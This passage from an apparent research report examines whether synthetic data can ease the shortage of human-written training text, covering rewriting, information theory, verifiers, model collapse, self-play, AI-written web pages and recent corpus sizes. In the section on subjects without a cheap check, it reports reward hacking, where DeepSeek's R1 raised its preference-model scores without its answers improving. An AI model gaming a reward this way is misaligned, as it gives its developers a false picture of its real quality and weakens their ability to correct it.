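SYNTH's weakness is breadth. Its models, trained on a thousandfold expansion of the chosen articles, did well on facts from those articles. The 600-million-parameter model got 79% of its checkable claims right, compared with 66% for Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on over 200 times as many tokens. They did much worse on tests that require broad knowledge. *It's All Training* also describes a test on 600 Wikipedia articles outside the chosen set. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer about 67% of them, compared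 with 20% for articles in the set, and the accuracy of its checkable claims fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters declined only 7%, and 81% of its checkable claims were accurate.

### Rewriting compared with repetition

The multipliers from these studies can't be ranked directly because each uses a different baseline. Among the studies that give a precise figure, *BeyondWeb* reports the largest speed-up. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed 7.7 times fewer tokens to match one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. But the rewritten pages came from a carefully selected collection, so the figure includes the benefit of better source pages. Compared with another strong synthetic dataset, the speed-up was 2.7 times.

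The results for a fixed pool of text are easier to compare with the results for repetition. The table applies them to the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with demand growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. The two rows on repetition use the 2023 formula and the later work on weight decay.

| Technique | Gain | Delay of the data wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs | 2.6 times the reuse in the forecast | 13 months |
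| Larger models with strong weight decay | 2.09 times ordinary repetition | 10 months |
| 32 separate rewrites | 1.48 times tuned repetition | 5 months |
| 32 rewrites joined into one document | 1.64 times tuned repetition | 7 months |
| Documents stretched with reasoning | 1.80 times tuned repetition | 8 months |
| SynPro | 3.4 to 8.6 times plain repetition | 17 to 30 months |

The figures of 1.48 to 1.80 are the most trustworthy, since they measure loss on web text and use well-tuned repetition as the baseline. These gains are smaller than those from repetition itself, but they come on top of them. Rewriting also adds to the gains from ensembles. Kim and colleagues estimate that it lowers the best loss an ensemble could reach by at least 0.12. SynPro might delay the data limit by much longer, but its baseline is weaker and its tests make it look better than it is. The estimated delays from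 rewriting also assume that results from models with at most 2 billion parameters would hold at a vastly larger scale.

Rewriting could add more by making usable the pages that developers now discard. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, and the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Using rewritten high-quality pages instead gave 14.3. If developers could use all the text on the web instead of a fifth of it, the stock would grow fivefold and they would run out of text 22 months later. That is an upper limit, because rewriting can't add facts to a page that has none, and part of the improvement again comes from the format.

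Computing power would not be a serious obstacle to generating the text. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce a public dataset of 486 billion tokens at about 33 million tokens per GPU-hour. At that speed, writing 32 versions of 100 trillion tokens of web pages, each as short as the rewrites in Kim and colleagues' experiment, would take about 55 million GPU-hours, or 23 days on 100,000 GPUs. Training a trillion-parameter model on the result would take nearly 900 times as much computation per token as generating it with SmolLM2.

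## Can a model's output contain more than it was trained on?

Rewriting a page can't recover what its author knew but left out, which leads to the strongest objection to synthetic data. A model computes its output from its training data, its prompt and some random numbers, so the output should never contain more information about the world than those inputs do.

### The objection from information theory

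The objection rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let W be some feature of the world, X the data people have collected about it, and Y anything a program computes from X without consulting the world again. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people how they will vote, trains a model on their answers, and has it generate a million more. The result looks like an enormous poll, but its margin of error is still about three percentage points, because the simulated voters reproduce whatever was unrepresentative about the first thousand.

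The random numbers used to generate synthetic text add no information about how people vote, because they have nothing to do with it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues also point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that programs calculate these numbers, so the whole process of generating the text is deterministic. In classical information theory, a deterministic process can't add information.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns what a reader with unlimited computation could infer from the data, and it holds only if no other information enters between X and Y. Real models have limited computation, and developers often check a model's output against something outside the model.

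### Working things out in advance

The rules of long multiplication fit on a page, and anyone with those rules and enough time could fill in the 810,000-entry table of products of two three-digit numbers. The table therefore adds no information in the theorem's sense, but a student who has to answer within a second would still gain a lot from studying it. A language model could benefit in a similar way, because it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token.

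Finzi and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. They consider every program that can predict a dataset within a time limit T, and pick the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computation can find. The second term measures what still looks random to that learner. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity because no program can predict it. An endlessly repeated pattern also has almost none, because a tiny program can predict it perfectly. For a neural network, the researchers estimate epiplexity roughly as the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

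One experiment used cellular automata to test whether computation alone can create such structure. A language model was given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps of a fixed rule. The experiment compared three rules that are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

| Rule | Loss during training | What the data contained |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then stopped | Little to learn |
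| 30 | Did not fall | Apparent randomness |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Much learnable structure |

Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. The rule doesn't specify these patterns, but a model that can't simulate all 48 steps can use them to predict the result. Computation can therefore produce useful training data, though how useful the data is depends mostly on which computation a developer chooses.

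The benefit also depends on the model being trained, and a large model may learn nothing from data that teach a small one a great deal. When Finzi and colleagues let a model work through the intermediate rows, it eventually did better than one that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computation, it seems to have learned the simple rule, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

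Even rearranging data can help. Researchers trained models on records of chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them, so both versions contained the same information. Putting the position first made the text harder to predict, but the resulting models were as good as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

This answers the objection in principle but gives little indication of how much a developer would gain. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task. In the experiments by Stern and colleagues, training briefly on cellular automata led to a higher loss on web text than training on web text throughout. The theory also proves only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which is far slower than it seems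 to grow in real text.

### What an imperfect verifier can do

A verifier breaks the theorem's other condition by adding new information after the model has written its text. A single verdict carries little information, but a developer can collect millions of them. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, learning which one provides about 10 bits.

Verifiers differ in what their verdicts add. A laboratory test or a person's judgement can supply facts about the world that the training data lacked. A proof checker is a fixed program, so strictly speaking its verdicts are another case of working things out in advance. This distinction hardly matters for the model being trained, because it could not have reached the proof checker's verdicts reliably by itself.

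Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, and found that it could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it listed 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%.

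They then worked out how good a verifier has to be. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the generator gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Right answers outnumber wrong ones among those it keeps if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and perfectly inaccurate above it. The errors average out, so the result depends only on whether most of the kept answers are right. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are equal, and the generator must be right more than half the time. If the verifier keeps every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, the generator can be wrong up to 91% of the time.

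Feng and colleagues partly tested the theory by having the eigenvalue network label up to 10 million new matrices and training new networks on the results. Without a verifier, even a network trained on 10 million examples, fifty times the original data, did worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The generator was wrong about 80% of the time, so by the formula, new networks could outperform it only if the verifier let through at most a quarter of the wrong answers. In practice, they did so even when the verifier let through about half. One likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, whereas in the theory every wrong answer to a question is the same.

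Their other experiment shows that choosing a verifier is difficult. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and tried several ways of selecting from those summaries. Training on the eighth that overlapped most with the professional summaries produced a better model than training on all the professional summaries. But that verifier requires a human summary of each article, so it doesn't reduce the amount of human writing needed.

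Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama 2, but using it to select summaries worked only about as well as choosing at random. Letting Llama 2 keep the summaries it rated most probable worked better, and the model trained on those summaries surpassed the generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the articles, most of which the generator had not seen in training, so new human text still entered the process. Song and colleagues saw code models get worse over several rounds despite similar self-selection.

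### Where repeated checking leads

The theory by Feng and colleagues covers a single round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds in which a model generates data, a verifier discards some of it, and the model retrains on the rest. They used linear regression, with a verifier that has its own imperfect estimate, θ_c, of the true parameters. The verifier accepts a data point if it is close enough to the prediction from θ_c.

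One round of this can improve the model, because discarding implausible data removes some of the random error in the first estimate. It also introduces the verifier's bias. Over many rounds, the bias wins. If θ_k is the model after k rounds, then

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k)·E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + noise

where ρ is less than 1 and the noise vanishes if the amount of verified data keeps growing. The model ends up at θ_c, whatever the original human data said. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

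For example, suppose the true value of a parameter is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and the model starts at 8. If each round closes a fifth of the gap to the verifier's estimate, the model reaches 9.98 after seven rounds, but by round 20 it has drifted to 10.47. A model that started at 10.2 would become less accurate with each round.

Accumulating data without a verifier can only limit the error. A verifier can make a model better than its original data, but only up to the verifier's own standard.

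Yi and colleagues saw the predicted early gains and plateau in neural networks. They trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits and, in each of 40 rounds, kept the best tenth of its output as judged by a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the final model scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. Weaker verifiers made the gains stop early or reverse. In this experiment, the loop passed on information from human data that the verifier had seen and the generator had not. To go beyond human data altogether, a developer needs a verifier whose standard doesn't come from human examples.

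### Games with exact rules

Board games provide such a verifier. As *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from databases of recorded games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

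AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. It starts with random parameters. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore many continuations, which usually produces a better choice than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine who has won. Training then adjusts the network to predict the result and imitate the search's choices. The next games use the improved network, which makes the search better.

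AlphaZero trained recursively with no human data, yet it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72. It also rediscovered the twelve openings people play most often. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate the games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network, so most of the computing went into making data.

AlphaZero avoids collapse because both its search and the rules of chess correct the network during training. The search uses extra computation to find better moves, and the rules determine each game's result without bias, which is the only case in which Yi and colleagues' theory predicts continuing improvement. The data-processing inequality still holds, since everything AlphaZero learned follows from the rules, but the network ends up with megabytes of knowledge that nobody could have gotten just by reading the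 rules.

### Mathematics and code with checkable answers

Language models can learn from a similar loop wherever a program can check their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and reports that developers often use it in fine-tuning. The best-documented example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program compared each final answer with the known one or ran the code against a set of tests, and gave a reward r. It then scored each attempt relative to the others:

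A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards)/(standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training made attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards for correctness are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs questions that the model solves sometimes but not always.

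DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During that training, it wrote about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 distinct questions.

Reasoning of this kind then became synthetic training data. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek had a later model generate many solutions, kept the best, and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples for R1. DeepSeek also used R1 to improve smaller models.

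It is less clear how much of this was new. DeepSeek concludes that the pre-trained model already had "substantial potential" for reasoning, and says the mathematics and code in the model's training text enabled it to produce plausible solutions. That text consisted of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. On this view, the verifier mostly made good answers more frequent, as it did for the eigenvalue network. But the loop can go further than a single round of selection, because a model that has learned to solve harder problems makes attempts that its predecessor would almost never have made.

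### A proof that nobody had written

Systems built on language models can produce knowledge absent from all human texts, as a proof released by Levent Alpöge in November 2026 shows. The proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, is of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

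The proof was checked without having to trust Claude or Alpöge. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean's main library confirmed that the theorem is exactly the statement experts had already vetted, that the code compiles, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files separately and found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

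The proof follows from those axioms, so a reader with unlimited computation would have gained nothing from it, but mathematicians had failed to find it for more than 160 years. The proof refutes the idea that a system trained largely on human writing can only recombine what people have already written down. It does not show that synthetic text improves pre-training, because the human-written text Claude was trained on, reinforcement learning and Alpöge's own work could all have contributed, and the Lean code also builds on published human results.

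Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so a developer who wanted training data that explains the proof well would need a different verifier. Rubinstein's guide for human readers reached 265 pages within two days and was still unfinished.

### Subjects without a cheap check

DeepSeek met this problem when it trained R1 on writing tasks. A fixed program can't tell whether an essay is good, so the company trained another model to predict which answers people would prefer. When R1 was trained too long on that model's scores, its scores rose without its answers improving, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage. The failure resembles the later rounds in Yi and colleagues' theory, where a model moves toward its verifier's judgments and away from the truth.

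People are better judges but far too slow. At five minutes each, marking R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have taken one person about 220 working years. Training on checkable subjects also doesn't reliably improve a model on other subjects. During one stage of R1's development that focused on reasoning, its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. In that stage, its score rose by about 6 points on one test of general helpfulness and fell by about 4 on another.

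In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought asks whether AI could keep speeding up AI research once models match the best people and have no better human data to learn from. Until now, developers have improved their data mostly by drawing on quality that already existed, for instance by filtering web pages, paying experts for demonstrations, or turning real software into exercises. Forethought calls the best data available this way the human-quality ceiling. To go above it, models have to construct better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training on the result, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search.

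Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it. It argues that progress would slow once, at the ceiling, but could still accelerate afterwards, because even if every later step takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each can be shorter than the one before. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there has not slowed, the effect must be small.

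New ideas would cause a further delay. Models learn today's techniques from millions of human-written explanations and examples, but a technique that an AI has just invented has none. Models need many examples to learn a concept, so a few papers by the inventor would not be enough. Forethought thinks models could generate a broad set of explanations and uses of the technique, though this would take considerable computation.

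The weakest step is the assumption that the handicap stays about the same above the ceiling. It may hold in mathematics, since a proof checker works equally well on proofs that no person can follow. In subjects where the verifier is a person or another model, checking could become harder as the work improves. Yi and colleagues' result implies that a loop with a fixed verifier would then settle at the verifier's level, so the verifier would also have to improve for the model to keep improving.

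## Is AI-written text degrading the web as a source of data?

In laboratory studies of model collapse, researchers choose what each new model trains on. Models also train on each other's output through the web, in a loop that nobody designed. People publish text from many models, crawlers copy it along with human writing, and developers train new models on the copies. Models have written or edited between a tenth and a third of English web pages, depending on how researchers count. It is much less certain that this text makes the web a worse source of training data, because the closest thing to a direct test dates from 2024, when the web contained far less AI text.

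### How much web text do models write?

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. It scored the text with Open Pangram, a detector whose scale runs from 0 (all human) to 1 (all AI), and flagged every page that scored at least 0.2. It flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot. It also flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which Pew attributes mostly to error. Open Pangram agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96% of a sample of 62,370 pages.

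Many pages in any snapshot of the web predate chatbots. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the AI-written share was 35%. However, only 10 to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and they are not a random sample of all pages.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector, plus a second detector for English, on 5.1 million pages in all languages. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. For English-only pages, the estimate is 33%, more than three times Pew's.

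Two differences in method can explain up to about half of that gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive, while Pew's description of its method mentions no minimum length. They also corrected for the detector's mistakes. If a detector flags a share q of all pages, catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true share of AI pages is

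(q − f)/(s − f)

On English test data, Open Pangram caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated texts. Correcting for that rate and Pew's 1% error rate raises the 10% figure to 12.6%. If all of this AI text were on the 58% of pages that are long enough to count, it would make up 22% of those pages. The rest of the gap probably comes from the detector's settings. At Visokay and colleagues' setting, the detector flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, so this setting is more sensitive than Pew's and should catch more lightly edited text.

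Visokay and colleagues give an interval of 22.9 to 24.4%, which looks too narrow. In tests on languages other than English, the detector caught only 36% of AI text, so correcting for the misses nearly triples the count in those languages. The data also can't separate a rise in AI text from a change in the share the detector misses.

Other researchers count new text or whole websites. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English websites from the Internet Archive. Graphite, a marketing firm, sampled new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for websites whose prose is mostly machine-written.

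| Study | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Websites first seen in early 2026 | 21% |

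The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite's share has stayed near 50% for five quarters. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Europol had forecast a much higher figure for 2026, 90% of online content. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before 2025 to 8.1 since. Both findings can be right, because AI text can keep building up on the web even if its share of new text is constant. A plateau can also mean that a detector no longer recognises text from the latest models. He and Govindan suspect this is why their figure fell after peaking at 25% in the first half of 2025.

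### Which laboratory results apply?

In the recursive experiments, keeping the original human data did the most to prevent collapse. Developers who train models on web text can easily do this because Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008 and new pages do not alter the old snapshots.

The share of AI text is a poor guide to the harm it does. Du and colleagues found clear harm at synthetic shares not much higher than the share that worked best for Kang and colleagues' rephrased text. How the text was produced and what developers filter out matter more.

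Filters remove most of the obvious nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of pages filled with randomly chained words. A reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept only 3.0% of the maze pages that Common Crawl had captured. One maze page got into the released FineWeb dataset and contains the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

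Fluent machine text passes filters much more easily. He and Govindan found their machine-written websites among pages that had already passed a filter designed for training data. Synthetic text can also score higher than human text. *It's All Training* reports average scores of 2.23 for the synthetic SYNTH corpus, 1.64 for Wikipedia pages and 1.21 for ordinary FineWeb pages, on the 0-to-5 scale of the classifier that selects FineWeb-Edu. SYNTH consists of purpose-made teaching material, so machine-written advertising might score lower. Still, these results cast some doubt on the rise in educational scores that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in web text since 2022, because a classifier that favours the way models write could produce the same rise.

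Choosing sources carefully reduces the amount of AI text collected, even without a detector. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The share is 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses.

People can add information by editing or selecting what a model writes, much as a verifier does. For example, someone who has a model tidy up their account of a repair contributes facts the model never had. But many publishers seem to check very little. A study by He and Govindan found 18 websites that all earned money through one advertising account and had over 290,000 posts between them. On another site, the car-maintenance guides published after ChatGPT's release all began with a stray formatting code, which suggests that nobody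 read them before publication.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the text was getting worse, using 33 monthly samples. In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning. The average similarity was 0.070 between AI pages and 0.053 between other pages, on a scale where 1 means identical, so two random pages still have little in common. They found no significant change in the rate of false statements or the variety of writing styles, but with so few months, they could have missed a moderate effect.

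Most laboratory experiments repeatedly train a single model on its own output, while the web's AI text comes from many models. Errors specific to one model should partly cancel out, but patterns the models share will not. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes are about twice as common on recent pages as in 2023, and that phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" are nearly three times as common. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether collapse happens at all when many different models are involved.

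### Training on crawls from before and after ChatGPT

Hugging Face ran the most direct test in 2024, while building FineWeb. For each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, its researchers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and averaged their test scores. To track AI text, they counted expressions that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". These became much more common from 2023, yet models trained on the latest snapshots did well. The researchers concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

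This evidence is weak. Models trained on some snapshots were far worse than those trained on others, for reasons the researchers could not identify, so a small effect of AI text would be hard to detect. Ordinary test scores also measure little of what a model knows about rare facts, which recursive training tends to remove first. There was also much less AI text at the time. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 7% of .com pages contained it in early 2024, less than a quarter of the share in August 2026.

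Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the newer snapshots. A good one would train some models on an unaltered 2026 snapshot and others on a copy with the AI pages replaced by human pages on the same subjects. It would then compare the models' loss on recent human writing and their knowledge of rare facts.

### Telling human text from machine text

The simplest defence is to use old copies of the web. When Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector on 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had captured before 2022, it flagged only two as AI-written. The date of the copy matters more than the age of the website. Of the 2,470 mostly machine-written websites that He and Govindan found through Bing searches, 68% had existed before 2023. One had belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

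Newer text needs some other sign of its origin. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words so that a program can recognise the output later. Many countries have passed rules that rely on watermarks or detection, but Dolezal and colleagues warn that people can easily get around text watermarks. They suggest provenance records instead, which use cryptographic signatures to show that a text came from a person. These records help only where authors use them, and a person could still sign text that a model wrote.

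Detectors don't need authors to cooperate, but they miss a lot of AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 328 of every 1,000 English pages contain AI text. At the error rates given above, a developer who used Open Pangram would remove 238 of those 328 pages, along with 30 human-written ones. About 12% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text.

The latest models are harder to detect. He and Govindan used Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to two language models. It missed all 67 websites they made with a site builder in September 2026, and all the test sites they made with several 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages they gave it, half of them machine-written. But checking 100,000 websites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

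Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose checking whole collections of text instead of single pages. Their tool measures the variety of the vocabulary, how sharply the frequencies of word sequences fall off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how far these three numbers lie from their usual values in human text:

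s = √((f − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f − μ))

Here f holds the three numbers, μ holds their averages in known human text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A developer can discard the parts of a collection with the highest scores.

In tests on four small models, the tool from Myakala and colleagues gave a machine-written document a higher score than a human one 82 to 96% of the time. Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and the largest generator had 135 million parameters. In another test, on artificially repetitive text, vocabulary variety alone ranked collections slightly better than the full score did. Myakala and colleagues also couldn't show that discarding suspicious text improves a model, because the AI text in their experiment had done no harm. When they discarded too much, the model lost facts. The tool therefore still needs testing on text from modern models.

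### Dilution and displacement

AI text can reduce the supply of human writing in two ways. One is dilution, which leaves the human text on the web but makes it harder to find. If 24% of pages contain AI text, a developer has to collect 1.3 times as many pages to get the same number without it. At the price He and Govindan give, checking the 1.6 billion usable pages in a typical Common Crawl snapshot with the commercial detector would cost over $100 million, though a large customer would presumably pay less.

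The spread of AI text on the web hardly changes when developers will run out of human-written text. Even if they discarded every page with AI text and the stock shrank by 24%, the forecast date would move only four months earlier.

Displacement happens when people write less in public. Someone who would once have posted a programming question on a site such as Stack Overflow can ask a chatbot instead, so neither the question nor an expert's answer reaches the web. Page counts are only indirect evidence of this. He and Govindan compared how many new pages the Internet Archive captured from established websites before and after ChatGPT's release. Sites that are now mostly machine-written typically had 2.3 times as many new pages after the release as before, while other sites had 0.7 times as many. People may be writing less on those other sites, but websites also add fewer pages as they age,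 and the archive may have changed what it collects.

The forecast date would barely change in this case either, because it depends little on how fast the web grows. Developers would still have the old archives, but less human writing about new events, new software and other subjects that people used to explain to one another in public.

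## Have the largest recent models reached the limit?

Villalobos and colleagues projected that the largest training sets would grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would become about 58 trillion in 2026, and the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 in April 2024 would become 86 trillion by April 2026. The training sets that developers have described are much smaller, and the largest date from spring 2025. It is unclear whether a shortage of text is responsible, because developers have also learned to get more from each token and have moved computation to reinforcement learning.

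### Corpora since 2024

Companies that release their models for others to run often publish the number of tokens they trained on. Meta, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have all done so, and DeepSeek's report on V4 gives a figure of more than 32 trillion. The table also draws on three other reports: Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at a university in Abu Dhabi.

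| Model | Date | Training tokens | Known synthetic or repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | About 40 trillion, including images | Unclear |
| Qwen3 | Spring 2025 | 36 trillion | Trillions of synthetic tokens |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 trillion | Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | Unclear |
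| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | Over 32 trillion | Unclear |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion | No synthetic text, about 13 trillion repeats |
| K2-Horizon, four mid-sized models | November 2026 | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion synthetic tokens |

In the first year, the largest text corpus grew from 15 trillion tokens to 36 trillion, a factor of 2.4, which matched the forecast. At that rate it would have passed 130 trillion by November 2026, but none of the 2026 models in the table used more than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3. Their developers were mostly catching up. DeepSeek, for example, went from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024 to over 32 trillion for V4.

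The largest corpus grew by an average factor of about 1.4 a year over the whole period. If it kept growing at that pace, it would match the forecast stock of 300 trillion tokens around the start of 2033, just after the forecast's 80% interval ends.

The totals also hide how much of the text is new to the model. Microsoft AI gives the best breakdown, in trillions of tokens:

| Kind of text | Distinct tokens collected | Tokens trained on | Average passes |
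|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Microsoft AI collected 29.2 trillion distinct tokens and trained its model on 30 trillion, but at most 17 trillion of the training tokens were distinct. The other 13 trillion were repeats, mostly of code, while over 12 trillion tokens that the company had collected and cleaned went unused. The company had too little mathematical text but more ordinary web text than it wanted.

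The forecast assumes a stock of about 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable web text, which only a developer with all of Google's index could reach. Microsoft AI combined Common Crawl with pages from its own crawler and ended up with about 16 trillion tokens of general web and multilingual text, closer to the 26 trillion that the forecast's assumptions imply for Common Crawl alone. Microsoft AI filtered strictly and removed near-duplicates, so a less selective developer would have kept more. Even so, the stock available to a single company is probably well below 100 trillion tokens.

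The most capable models may have used much more text than the ones in the table. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their current corpora, so outsiders have to estimate it from training computation. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. If computation had grown as the forecast assumed, the largest runs would have reached 1.6 to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, at least 16 times the 10^26 FLOP McCandlish cited.

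By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens. The figure is higher for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, called the active ones, on each token. Microsoft AI treats 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter as near the optimum for its own design, which would mean 41 to 58 trillion tokens. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), co-written by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, says that developers overtrain leading models by up to a factor of 100. Measured against the rule of 20, that would mean up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, or 183 trillion tokens for the same compute. The public record is therefore not enough to determine whether a closed lab used about as much text as Meta did in 2024 or ten times as much.

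### With and without synthetic text

Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models in pre-training, and it tried to remove AI-written pages from the sources it collected. It wanted the model to learn from human knowledge rather than by imitating other models. The company argues that a model acquires abilities faster through imitation but ends up less robust and harder to steer through long reinforcement learning. It did use language models to clean some of the text, but they could only keep or delete passages.

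The same rule applied to mid-training, in which the model trained on 3.55 trillion more tokens selected from the same sources. The rule did not apply to reinforcement learning, so even this model learned partly from its own output.

Without synthetic text, Microsoft AI had to repeat its scarcest sources, and it took several precautions against overfitting. It allowed no dataset more than eight passes when choosing its mixture. It set stricter limits in mid-training for sources the model seemed to have memorised. To identify these, it measured how much of the recent fall in loss came from tokens the model already predicted with about 99% confidence. It also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. Dropout is unusual in training large language models, but the company found that it helped alongside weight decay.

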